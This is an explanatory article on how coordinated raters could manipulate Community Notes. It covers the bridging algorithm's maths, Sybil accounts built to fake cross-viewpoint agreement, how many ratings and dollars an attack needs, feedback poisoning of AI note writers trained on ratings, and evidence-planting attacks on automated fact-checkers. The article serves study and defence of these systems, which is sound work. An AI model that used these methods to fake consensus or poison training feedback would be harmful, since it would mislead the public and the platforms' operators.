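# Coordinated manipulation of fact-checking systems through user feedback

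## How do fact-checking systems learn from users, and who would want to mislead them?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and telling people the answer. In *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking*, Das, Liu and colleagues (2023) split automated fact-checking into four steps: picking a claim worth checking, finding evidence, judging the claim against that evidence, and explaining the judgment. They expected practical tools to keep people involved instead of automating everything, which is roughly what happened on the big social media platforms.

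A fact-checking system that learns from its users is a human-in-the-loop system. It uses machine learning, so it picks up patterns from examples rather than only following rules a programmer wrote, and its outputs or later training depend on continuing user feedback. That feedback can be a flag on a suspicious post, a rating of someone else's correction, or a thumbs-down on an AI's answer. Each piece gives one user a little influence over what everyone else sees. People who agree beforehand on what feedback to give can pool that influence, and some of them will want the system to get things wrong.

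Most of the evidence on this comes from Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write short corrections, called notes, and other users, called raters, judge whether the notes are helpful. It began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar programmes. X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can study how it works. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. Only 9% of the notes ever appear to the general public.

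### One claim, from flag to training data

Suppose a post on X says that a city has closed half of its polling places before an election. The city's list shows that it closed three and moved several dozen to new addresses.

The loop starts when a user flags the post by requesting a note, which any X account with a verified phone number can do. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 5.9 million requests from 1.7 million users in the feature's first ten months. At the time, a post needed only five requests before X alerted its "top writers", the small group of contributors whose earlier notes had done well, but just 6.3% of requested posts got that far. Top writers don't have to respond to an alert, and Chuai and colleagues estimated that requests led one to write a note only about 12% of the time. A later analysis, *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on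 Social Media* (2026), found that showing requests to top writers makes them write sooner. Flags therefore have at least some influence on what gets checked.

User requests probably influence Community Notes more now that much of the writing is automated. X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how those programs find posts to write about. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes at X, so this is the operator's own account. X sorts candidate posts into feeds by how many users have requested a note, and also counts less direct signals, such as people asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Requesters can also suggest sources, and the most popular suggestions go directly into the instructions of one of the AI writers.

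Next, a person, a program, or both together write the note: "The city closed three polling places and moved others", with a link to the list. In Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, Grok drafts a note, users rate it and write suggestions, and Grok rewrites it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, collected 211,850 ratings and suggestions from the first three months. Grok most often adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether the post deserved a note.

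Raters then mark the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can tick reasons, such as weak sources. A bridging algorithm uses these ratings to decide whether to show the note under the post. It favours notes that win approval from people who usually disagree, rather than simply counting votes. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and about five before the system can mark it as not helpful. The decision can still change for two weeks, after which X locks it.

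X keeps the ratings and can use them to train AI. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training note-writing AI on the community's own ratings, and X now does so. Its Community Writer, the largest of the AI programs that propose notes, includes a version of Grok with extra training on what people had previously found helpful. The Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X showed in June 2026. The ratings on the polling-place note could therefore very slightly affect how a model words a note about vaccines the following year.

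### Feedback that counts now and feedback that teaches

A rating can do two different jobs in this loop, and an attacker might care about either.

In the first case, the system counts the feedback towards a verdict. Ten people rate the polling-place note, the algorithm recalculates, and the note appears or disappears. The effect is quick and mostly confined to that note. It is also fairly easy to undo, because if X discovers that six of the ten ratings came from one person, it can discard them and recalculate.

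In the second, the rating becomes an example from which a model learns. Nothing visible happens at first, but later the model behaves a little differently, even on claims that none of those raters saw. Deleting the bad ratings does not remove what the model has already learned from them, so somebody has to retrain it or correct it in some other way. Feedback poisoning means giving feedback to change what a model learns, against the wishes of the people who run it. It usually works through preference training, which makes a language model more likely to produce the kind of answer that people approved.

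The two are harder to separate in practice. The Community Writer has a component that checks the ratings on its own notes every 60 seconds and deletes a note that looks unlikely to succeed. It can do this after three or four ratings if its prediction is confident enough. This component was trained on past ratings and responds to current ones. Another component reads the 100 most recent notes that users liked and the 100 most recent that they rejected, and blocks new drafts that repeat the mistakes of the rejected notes. Recent ratings therefore affect new notes without any retraining.

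An older design shows how much depends on whether users share their feedback. *Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) describes a web tool that took a claim and fetched news articles about it. For each article, the tool estimated the source's reputation and whether the headline supported or denied the claim, then used these estimates to calculate the probability that the claim was true. Users could override both estimates with sliders, and the verdict updated immediately.

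They had good reason to want sliders, because the tool's two classifiers were right only about 70% of the time, and on a false claim about the golfer Tiger Woods the tool misclassified eight out of ten headlines. In an experiment with 109 paid participants, those who had sliders scored about 1.7 points more per claim, on a scale where a right answer earned up to 20, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The gains came on claims where the tool did badly, and the sliders seem to have misled some people when it was already right.

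Changes a user made with the sliders appeared only on that user's own screen, so a partisan could set every hostile newspaper to "low reputation" without misleading anyone else. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that "groups with competing interests" would try to manipulate the tool if it passed corrections on to other people. Community Notes does share its users' contributions with others.

Two other attacks on fact-checking systems are easy to confuse with manipulated feedback. One is to plant false evidence where an automated checker will find it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), lists this among the main types of attack. In laboratory tests reported in *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), planted passages reversed the checker's verdict 86% of the time on average, although they made up less than a millionth of the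 document collection. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) targeted more careful checkers, which first break a claim into smaller questions. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack worked 42.4% of the time on one such system and 46.0% on another. The other attack is to fake the public reaction to a story, because some detectors use comments and shares as clues. In *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020), machine-written comments made five fake-news detectors classify stories as real about 94% of the time. Both attacks alter the material a system reads about a claim, whereas manipulated feedback distorts what people appear to think of the claim or its correction, so even a system that checks its sources perfectly would be vulnerable to it.

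### What an attacker wants and what an attacker has

People who spread false posts have a reason to attack notes, because notes reduce resharing. Laprevotte cites studies in which a note cut the resharing of a misleading post by 45% to 62%. For someone who posted the false claim about polling places to keep people at home or to make them angry, a note would prevent about half of the post's further spread.

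An attacker's most obvious aim is suppression, which means keeping a true correction from appearing or getting it taken down. This is made easier by the fact that more than nine in ten notes fail even without an attack. Publishing a false correction is harder, because it requires fabricated consensus, meaning apparent agreement between people of different views. But the attacker also gains more if it succeeds, since the platform then labels a lie as context that other users found helpful.

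A third aim is to make the public stop trusting corrections altogether, which doesn't require any particular verdict. A few absurd notes can be enough, or good notes that keep disappearing. Even the suspicion of manipulation does damage. According to Laprevotte, Meta concluded that its own notes system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend the pilot to more countries.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, worries in its March 2026 advisory opinion *Community Notes* that disinformation networks, governments, and armed groups and their supporters might try to manipulate community notes. According to the Board, the notes rely on diverse, independent contributors who rate in good faith, an assumption that may fail where someone has already shown they can run many accounts together. The Board advised Meta to leave countries with a history of disinformation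 networks out of its first expansion, and it expects AI to make these networks easier to run.

Attackers need accounts, and platforms restrict which ones can contribute. Meta's *Community Notes* page requires a contributor to be over 18, with an account more than six months old and in good standing, and either a verified phone number or two-factor login. An honest user with an established account can meet these requirements in a few minutes. Someone who wants fifty accounts needs fifty old ones and probably many SIM cards, which is inconvenient but feasible for a government or a marketing firm. The six-month requirement is a bigger obstacle than phone verification, because accounts created on the day of a scandal can't be used until long after it breaks.

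*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and X's own team, describes what a capable attacker could do to Community Notes. The attacker controls several accounts and can rate any note, since X does not assign notes to raters. They can also download all past notes and ratings, after a 48-hour delay, and run X's published code to estimate how the algorithm represents each account. The delay is a real obstacle because a new note's outcome may be decided within two days, so the attacker has to guess its current standing. X forbids coordinated manipulation and can suspend the accounts involved, but only after someone notices the manipulation.

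If X stopped publishing its data, attackers would find it harder to study the system, but outside researchers would lose the data they use to look for manipulation. Selvam and colleagues relied on the open data for their analysis. Meta has told the Oversight Board that it plans to publish comparable data.

### Why honest and dishonest ratings look alike

If the note about polling places got ten "not helpful" ratings in an hour, there would be at least four possible explanations.

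The ratings may come from sincere partisans. A rater without a car may feel that a polling place five miles further away is as good as closed, and that the note is a quibble on behalf of the city government. The rater can reach this view of what matters in the story without anyone suggesting it. This kind of bias is common. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that raters judge the same content differently depending on their partisan lean. Platforms knew this long before Community Notes. In 2018 the South China Morning Post quoted a Facebook manager saying that people often report a story as false because they disagree with its premise or want to hurt a particular publisher.

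Raters may also be sincere but organised. *Hijacking Community Notes*, a blog post from ActiveFence, which sells protection against online abuse, describes an influential user who received a note on some misleading financial claims, called the note a lie, and asked followers to downvote it. Many of those followers may have believed the user, and they were real people with one account each, but they still gave the rating the user had asked for.

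Paid raters are also real people with ordinary account histories, but they give the rating they are paid to give. The last type is controlled accounts (also called Sybil accounts), where one person or organisation runs all ten accounts and presents each as an independent user.

The algorithm receives the same kinds of data in all four cases: an account, a note, a rating, a time, and perhaps a ticked reason. None of these records the user's motive. A burst of ratings within an hour can be a sign of coordination, but honest users also arrive in bursts when a post goes viral. Even after tracing a coordinated effort to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts during the 2024 British election, the news site Indicator could not establish who was behind it.

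A partisan skew in the results does not show that users coordinated either, because two groups on the same platform can lean in opposite directions without anyone organising them. Chuai and colleagues found that, among posts for which users had requested notes, those by Republicans were more likely to receive one than those by Democrats. This could just as well reflect the content of the posts, since notes also went more often to posts that an AI model had judged more misleading. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) cites evidence that the people who request notes disproportionately pick out posts by Democrats.

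The four cases differ in how many independent judgments stand behind the ten ratings. Ten sincere partisans have made ten judgments, however biased, while ten controlled accounts have made only one. The followers of an angry influencer fall somewhere in between, and it is hard to say where. It therefore makes sense to define a coordinated group by its members' agreement on what feedback to give, whether or not they believe it. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues (2025) similarly define the bad raters in their simulations by whether they misrate everyone's notes or only one side's, without modeling motive.

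## How does Community Notes turn conflicting ratings into a decision?

If a platform only counted ratings, the side that brought more accounts would decide which corrections appear. Community Notes started with a method close to simple counting. In early 2021, when Twitter called the pilot Birdwatch, a note needed at least five ratings, and 84% of them had to be "helpful".

That year, in *HawkEye*, Mujumdar and Kumar simulated an attack on this rule using all the notes and ratings from roughly the first eleven weeks. For each tweet, they picked a note at random from those not ranked first. They then added fake accounts one at a time, each rating the chosen note helpful and the leading note unhelpful, until the chosen note ranked first. Most tweets had no qualifying note yet, and for these the attack most often took five fake accounts. Five was also the minimum number of ratings the rule required,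 so the attacker usually had no opposing ratings to outweigh, in part because 45% of the notes had no ratings at all.

A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. A threshold of 84%, already far above a simple majority, makes bad notes harder to promote, but it also makes good notes easier to block. If a note has five "helpful" ratings and one "not helpful" rating, only 83% of its ratings are "helpful", so a single hostile account could keep it hidden. Lowering the threshold helps against blocking but makes bad notes easier to promote again.

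Twitter's solution was to take into account who usually agrees with whom. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who all worked at Twitter, describe the bridging algorithm that replaced the 84% rule in *Birdwatch*. X still uses a version of their method. The five-account attack applied to the old rule, and Selvam and colleagues point out that its results do not carry over to the new algorithm.

### Who has published the details

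Of the four platforms with such systems, X is the only one whose decisions outsiders can recompute. According to X's *Open-source code*, running the public code on the public ratings reproduces X's scores and statuses.

Researchers disagree about whether Meta's algorithm is public. Meta announced in *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) that it would start from X's open-source algorithm and improve on it over time. Selvam and colleagues therefore count Meta's algorithm as disclosed, the only one they know of besides X's. Laprevotte calls it closed-source, and *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* treats both Meta's and TikTok's systems as inaccessible to researchers. Laprevotte's description seems more accurate in practice, because outsiders can't see what Meta has changed since it started from X's algorithm. In September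 2026, Meta's *Community Notes* page still said the company was working out how best to share this information.

### The model

Imagine a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell contains 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Nearly all the cells are empty, because nobody rates more than a tiny fraction of the notes. Matrix factorization tries to explain the filled cells with a few numbers for each rater and each note. Streaming services use the same technique to guess which films a customer will like. In Community Notes, the prediction is:

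predicted rating = global average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint score × note's viewpoint score)

The global average measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful. Leniency measures how far an individual rater differs from that average. Accounting for it makes a "helpful" rating from someone who approves of everything count for less.

The viewpoint scores place raters and notes on a single line. The model adds the product of a rater's score and a note's score to its predicted rating, so the prediction rises when the two are on the same side of zero and falls when they are on opposite sides. For a note at +0.6, the predicted rating rises by 0.3 for a rater at +0.5 and falls by 0.3 for a rater at −0.5. The algorithm finds the line that best explains past disagreements, without data on how raters vote in elections. Selvam and colleagues report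 that this line typically corresponds to political orientation.

A note's helpfulness score is the part of its approval that the other terms in the formula can't account for. A streaming service would use the whole formula to predict each customer's ratings separately, but Community Notes uses this one score for everyone.

To find all these numbers, a computer searches for the values that minimise the following total:

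sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared averages, leniencies and helpfulness scores) + 0.03 × (sum of squared viewpoint scores)

The first part penalises bad predictions. The other two penalise large values, a technique called regularisation, which prevents extreme estimates based on only three or four ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so if partisanship can account for a note's popularity, the model mostly attributes it to partisanship. Wojcik and colleagues chose the larger penalty because they would rather miss some good notes than show bad ones.

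X recalculates all the scores about once an hour. Under the basic rule, a note appears if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint score is within 0.5 of zero. The note also has to pass several checks, including one that compares its score with ratings from randomly chosen users.

### Two notes and fifty raters

Suppose fifty people rate the note about the city's polling places. Forty have a viewpoint score of +0.5 and all find it helpful. The other ten have a score of −0.5 and all find it unhelpful.

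Selvam and colleagues observe that once the raters' viewpoint and leniency scores are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line, with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint score. The helpfulness score is the line's height at viewpoint zero minus a baseline set by the global average and the raters' leniency. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a baseline of 0.17 for every rater and ignore regularisation.

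The line for the polling-place note rises from 0 at −0.5 to 1 at +0.5, so its height at zero is 0.5. Subtracting 0.17 leaves a helpfulness score of 0.33, which is too low. The line's slope is 1, so the note also fails the viewpoint test and stays hidden despite 80% approval.

If the same fifty people rate another note and 70% of each side find it helpful, the line is flat at 0.7 and the helpfulness score is 0.53.

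| | Polling-place note | Other note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from raters at +0.5 | 40 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| "Helpful" from raters at −0.5 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 70% |
| Height of line at viewpoint zero | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Viewpoint score | 1.0 | 0 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

More supporters from the same side would not help the polling-place note. With 4,000 approving raters at +0.5 instead of 40, the line would still pass through the same two points. Support from the ten opponents would help. If two of them changed their minds, the helpfulness score would rise to 0.43, but the slope would be 0.8 and the note would still be hidden. Six would have to change their minds to bring the slope below 0.5. A few raters on the less represented side can therefore affect the decision more than a large number on the other side.

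Regularisation lowers both helpfulness scores, to roughly 0.30 and 0.42, without changing either result. It has a larger effect on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty is equivalent to giving every new note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With the 0.17 baseline, a note with eight ratings, all "helpful" and split evenly between the two sides, scores 0.39, while one with ten scores 0.44. This fits the estimate by X's team that a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

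### Whose ratings count

X runs the calculation twice. The first run gives each note a provisional result. X then removes the raters whose past ratings matched the results poorly and runs the calculation again.

Under the conditions in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater needs at least ten ratings, and at least 66% of their "valid" ratings must match the note's eventual status. A rating is valid only if the rater couldn't have known the outcome, which normally means they made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a verdict. Otherwise anyone could build a perfect record by agreeing with past verdicts. Ratings on notes that never receive a verdict don't affect the record.

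X also subtracts ten from a rater's number of correct ratings each time they mark as helpful a note that others overwhelmingly identify as harassment. A rater with 15 correct ratings out of 20 has a score of 0.75 and passes, but one such mistake lowers the score to 0.25. Raters who also write notes must have about five successful notes for every one that raters reject, and their notes must average a helpfulness score of at least 0.05.

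These filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings in the 2022 data, according to Wojcik and colleagues. They make the five-account attack much less practical because new accounts must first earn influence. But a good record only shows that a rater tends to agree with the eventual outcome, so a careful person who often disagrees with the consensus could lose influence, while a manipulator who rates easy notes sensibly could keep it.

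### Three possible results

Each note has one of three statuses. Selvam and colleagues counted them in X's data from January 2025, when there were 1.85 million notes.

| Status | Share of notes | Who sees the note |
|---|---|---|
| Currently Rated Helpful | 7.9% | Everyone who sees the post |
| Needs More Ratings | 88.1% | Contributors only |
| Currently Rated Not Helpful | 4.0% | Contributors only |

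About 60% of individual ratings in the same data were "helpful", but few notes got enough helpful ratings from both sides.

A note receives the "not helpful" status when its helpfulness score is low enough. The cutoff was −0.08 in 2022, and Selvam and colleagues use −0.05. Notes that score between the "helpful" and "not helpful" cutoffs remain in "Needs More Ratings". That name is somewhat misleading. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the American think tank R Street Institute, explains that the group mixes notes that few people have rated with notes that have plenty of ratings but lack agreement. The polling-place note, with its fifty ratings, would be in this group, and fifty more ratings with the same split wouldn't change its status.

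Many other notes just need more ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met all the main conditions except the helpfulness threshold. About a third were rated well enough that more ratings of the same kind would eventually let them pass. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

The share of notes that X publishes has risen a little, to 10.7% of those written between November 2025 and August 2026. Part of the reason may be the "Gaussian scorer", a second model that X added in late 2025. It can publish notes with fewer ratings, so a note no longer has to meet the basic rule to appear. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core model, only 59% of the notes X had published passed both of its thresholds, although the rebuilt model's scores matched X's only moderately well. Meta has published a smaller share, either because it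 is stricter or because its raters are less active. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reports that by September 2025 the company had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes.

### Is agreement a good substitute for accuracy?

The algorithm measures agreement between people who usually disagree, and X relies on this agreement as a sign that a note is accurate. The algorithm does not check the note against the city's list of polling places.

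It is reasonable to rely on agreement between groups with opposite biases, because when both approve of a note, its quality explains their approval better than bias does. This reasoning fails when both groups share the same mistake. It also fails when they disagree about whether a note is accurate, because a true note can then remain hidden.

The most direct evidence is a 2024 JAMA study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, assessed a random sample of 205 notes. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% were entirely accurate, 2% were partly accurate and one note (0.5%) was wrong. Nearly half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed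 research, and 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs.

This record is impressive, but it is relatively easy to be right about vaccines. There is a large scientific literature to check claims against, and one of the study's co-authors said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". An argument about what a politician meant is harder to settle and probably a more attractive target for manipulation. The published results also don't compare these notes with ones the algorithm rejected, so it is hard to know how much of the accuracy comes from bridging and how much from the people who choose to write notes about vaccines.

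Laprevotte cites research on other topics with similar results. In one comparison, early Birdwatch notes agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed, and in experiments, small, politically balanced crowds were as accurate as professionals. However, the crowds in the experiments judged what the researchers gave them, while Community Notes raters mostly choose what to rate.

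Wojcik and colleagues tested whether bridging picks better notes than the old 84% rule. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading tweets with a note and others the tweets alone. Notes chosen by the old rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, which was no better than the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree. Republicans also found these notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, compared with three points for Democrats.

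The 41% is probably too high, because Twitter used the same survey to choose between several candidate algorithms, and the one that scores best has usually had some luck. In a second survey of 15,935 people with new notes, the effect was 26%, but Twitter did not repeat the comparison with the old rule. Both surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds, which a persuasive false note could also do.

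These studies provide little evidence about how many accurate notes never appear. In comments to the Oversight Board, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, argued that notes tend to appear on low-stakes posts while highly polarising falsehoods go uncorrected. This is plausible under the model because a true note on a divisive subject is likely to get a steep line.

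A single line of disagreement may also be too simple. Wojcik and colleagues added a second line, but it barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. However, their data came from a small group of American users. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that people in other countries may be divided by ethnicity, religion, language and caste at the same time. If the algorithm's line separates two political parties that both consist mainly of the same ethnic majority, supporters of both could approve a false note about a minority.

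## Can a small group make a poor correction look like a consensus?

Opposing groups can sincerely agree on something that is wrong, but a coordinated group could also fake such agreement. Selvam and colleagues showed in 2026 how this might work, using the fact that the bridging algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint entirely from that rater's past ratings.

If someone rates notes the way people with a viewpoint score of −0.5 usually do, the algorithm gives that person a score near −0.5, whatever they believe and whoever pays them. A marketing firm with twelve accounts could therefore give them different rating histories so that the algorithm would treat them as people who usually disagree. If all twelve then rated the same note helpful, their ratings would look like agreement across viewpoints, even though the firm had decided all of them.

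The algorithm is working as designed, so X can't fix this as it would a programming error. Any bridging algorithm needs some record of who usually disagrees with whom. Asking raters about their politics would probably be worse, since lying in a questionnaire is easier than building up a false rating history.

### Twelve more ratings

The polling-place note in the earlier example was true, but a false note with the same ratings would get the same score. Suppose another note on the same post falsely claims that the city hasn't closed any polling places, and it gets the same fifty ratings, forty in favour at +0.5 and ten against at −0.5. Its score is also 0.33, so it correctly stays hidden.

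Now twelve controlled accounts rate the false note helpful. If all are at +0.5, the score stays at 0.33, because the raters on that side already approve unanimously. If they are at −0.5 instead, 12 of the 22 raters on that side approve, which raises that end of the line from 0 to 0.55. The line's height at viewpoint zero becomes 0.77, and subtracting the baseline of 0.17 leaves a score of about 0.60.

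| | Original fifty | Twelve more at +0.5 | Twelve more at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" from raters at +0.5 | 40 of 40 | 52 of 52 | 40 of 40 |
| "Helpful" from raters at −0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12 of 22 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Viewpoint score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Result | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |

Regularisation would lower the 0.60 to about 0.53, which is still enough. The ten people who know the note is false haven't changed their minds, but they are now a minority on their own side. Bridging protects the side with fewer raters from being outvoted by the other side but not from impostors, and that side is also the easier one to take over.

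Since at least 2004, researchers have studied a related problem in recommender systems, which suggest films or products. In a fake-profile attack, also called a shilling attack, someone adds fake users whose ratings push a product up or down. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), such attacks have worked in experiments on YouTube, Amazon and Yelp, and companies including Amazon and eBay have reported real ones. A successful attack on Community Notes would change what all users see. The attacker could prepare it using X's code and ratings, which are public, while companies like Netflix mostly keep theirs private.

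### The test on X's data

Selvam and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They disclose a conflict of interest, as four of the seven work on Community Notes at xAI and Selvam is a former intern on that team. Publishing a weakness in their own product counts in their favour, but they had also designed and deployed a defence before publication, which gave them an interest in presenting the problem as both serious and under control. Outsiders can check much of the work because it relies on public data and code.

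The researchers first tested whether one group could make its accounts look diverse. They took all public notes and ratings up to January 2025, including 126.9 million ratings, and added 100 simulated accounts. They gave each account a different target viewpoint score, spaced evenly between −0.5 and +0.5, and had it rate 100 randomly chosen existing notes. To choose the ratings, they used a model that predicts from a note's text how the algorithm will score it. They then ran matrix factorization on the real and simulated ratings together.

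The accounts ended up with viewpoint scores between −0.4 and +0.4, so a single team had produced what looked like a politically varied crowd. The predictions were only moderately accurate, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to understand each note very well. The 10,000 simulated ratings also made up less than one in 12,000 of the ratings in the data.

Next, Selvam and colleagues asked how many ratings such accounts would need to push a note over the threshold of 0.40. They looked at notes less than two weeks old, since X locks the results of older ones. For each note, a program added whichever single rating would raise the score most, recalculated the score, and repeated this until the note passed.

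The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten added ratings. In the middle column, the added raters' viewpoints stay within the range that the simulated accounts reached. The last column also allows more extreme viewpoints, which some real raters have.

| Note's starting helpfulness score | Viewpoints from −0.4 to +0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
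| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure, that a group could lift "up to 10.7%" of lower-quality notes, comes from the last column, so it assumes viewpoints that the simulated accounts did not reach. For accounts like those in the simulation, 7.0% is the better estimate. A group that recruited a few real partisans with long rating histories might get closer to 10.7%.

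The accounts don't need to match the best viewpoint exactly either. When the researchers randomly shifted each added rater by up to 0.15 from that viewpoint, the attack needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases.

The rows of the table overlap, and most of the vulnerable notes are near the threshold. The figures imply that a group of nine could lift about half of the notes between the median and 0.40, but none that raters had clearly rejected. Such a group is therefore unlikely to lift an absurd note that both sides dislike. It is more likely to succeed with a note that one side likes, or one that people find plausible but are not enthusiastic about.

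"Lower quality" here means only that a note has a low helpfulness score. Selvam and colleagues didn't check which notes were true, so some of the 10.7% may be accurate corrections on divisive subjects. Others may have lacked ratings, like many of the notes Laprevotte examined. Nine honest people from both sides could have helped these notes pass just as well as nine controlled accounts. The percentages therefore partly measure how many notes are close to passing, and X can't make all of them too hard for an attacker to pass without also making it harder for good notes to appear.

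### When a "not helpful" rating helps

Selvam and colleagues also found that marking a note "not helpful" can raise its helpfulness score. In their example, all of a note's raters have viewpoint scores around −0.5 and find it helpful. When another rater, further out on the same side at −1, marks the note "not helpful", the note's helpfulness score goes up.

This happens because the helpfulness score depends on the height of the line at viewpoint zero, where this note has no raters, so the algorithm has to extend the line from the raters it does have. The line is nearly flat at first, but the unfavourable rating at −1 pulls its left end down. The line now rises from left to right and is higher at zero than before. In effect, the algorithm treats the new rating as evidence that the note becomes more popular towards the centre.

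Without regularisation, a line through a rating of 0 at viewpoint −1 and a rating of 1 at −0.5 would reach 2 at viewpoint zero, twice the highest possible rating. X's penalties make the effect much smaller. With twenty approving raters at exactly −0.5 and the same baseline as before, the "not helpful" rating raises the score from about 0.31 to 0.34. A "helpful" rating from the same person would barely change the score.

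In general, the existing raters must be clustered on one side and the new rater must be further out on that side. In the example, the variance of the existing viewpoint scores (their average squared distance from the mean) must be below roughly 0.25. Selvam and colleagues call such cases rare. Attackers probably couldn't make much use of them, since the simulated accounts never got as far out as −1. A note liked by only one side would also fail another of X's checks, which requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

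Laprevotte describes the reverse problem, in which a "helpful" rating can lower a note's score if the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The model may count the extra approval as evidence that the note appeals to one side, and so lower its estimate of the note's general helpfulness. Voting theorists would say that the algorithm lacks monotonicity, the property that additional support never hurts. Investigators therefore can't treat a "not helpful" rating as proof that an account was working against a note.

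### What would it cost?

Selvam and colleagues estimated the cost of manipulating a single note with a simple formula:

cost = model training + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost per account) + (ratings needed × cost per rating)

They put the cost of model training at roughly zero, because the data is public and processing the text of every note costs less than $20, or nothing with a free trial. They priced an account at $3, the monthly cost of a cheap American phone plan, because contributors need a verified number. A rating takes about ten seconds, which costs around $0.05 at California's minimum wage. For a note that needs ten ratings, the total is:

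$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

This estimate is too low for someone who has no accounts yet. It includes only one month of phone service, but X requires accounts to be at least six months old. Ten phone plans for six months would cost $180. The formula also leaves out the ratings that give each account its apparent viewpoint. At 100 ratings per account, as in the simulation, those 1,000 ratings would add about $50, bringing the cost of the first manipulated note to around $230.

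However, phone verification itself can be much cheaper than $3. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of prices charged by sellers of fake-account verifications. For X, the average was $0.10 per account in the year to July 2025. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Numbers on physical SIM cards work better because platforms find them harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers. X accepts only trusted carriers, so the cheapest verifications may not work for Community Notes.

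The cost is therefore unlikely to stop a government or a company, even if the real figure is several times higher. Time and planning are bigger obstacles. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a representative of X told Canadian members of parliament that the company admits new contributors every week in a "randomized process", so an attacker can't be sure when an account will get in. The account then has to earn a good record, which it can't do by rating old notes as the simulated accounts did.

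A company that sells manipulation can meet these requirements long before it has a target. It can also reuse accounts across many notes, which lowers the cost of each note but leaves a longer record of the accounts acting together.

### Would it work on the live system?

The researchers did not manipulate any notes on X, and their percentages apply only to the core matrix factorization. X had other safeguards at the time and has since added a comparison with ratings it specifically requests from contributors.

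Some existing safeguards would do little against this attack. For example, a group with accounts on both sides can easily supply the required four "helpful" ratings from each side, as Selvam and colleagues acknowledge. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and can discard their ratings or recalculate the scores without them. In addition, it checks how a note would score without the most active 0.1% of raters. These last two measures should work better against a company that manipulates notes every day than against a group that saves its accounts for one important note.

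The percentages also leave out the viewpoint test, because Selvam and colleagues count a note as manipulated once its helpfulness score passes 0.40. In the simplified polling-place example, two added accounts at −0.5 would push the score past 0.40, but the note would need eleven to pass the viewpoint test. A note with strongly one-sided support can therefore be harder to publish than the study's measure suggests.

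The program that chose the added ratings had another advantage over a real attacker, because it had access to every rating a note had received so far. A real attacker might waste several ratings because of X's 48-hour delay.

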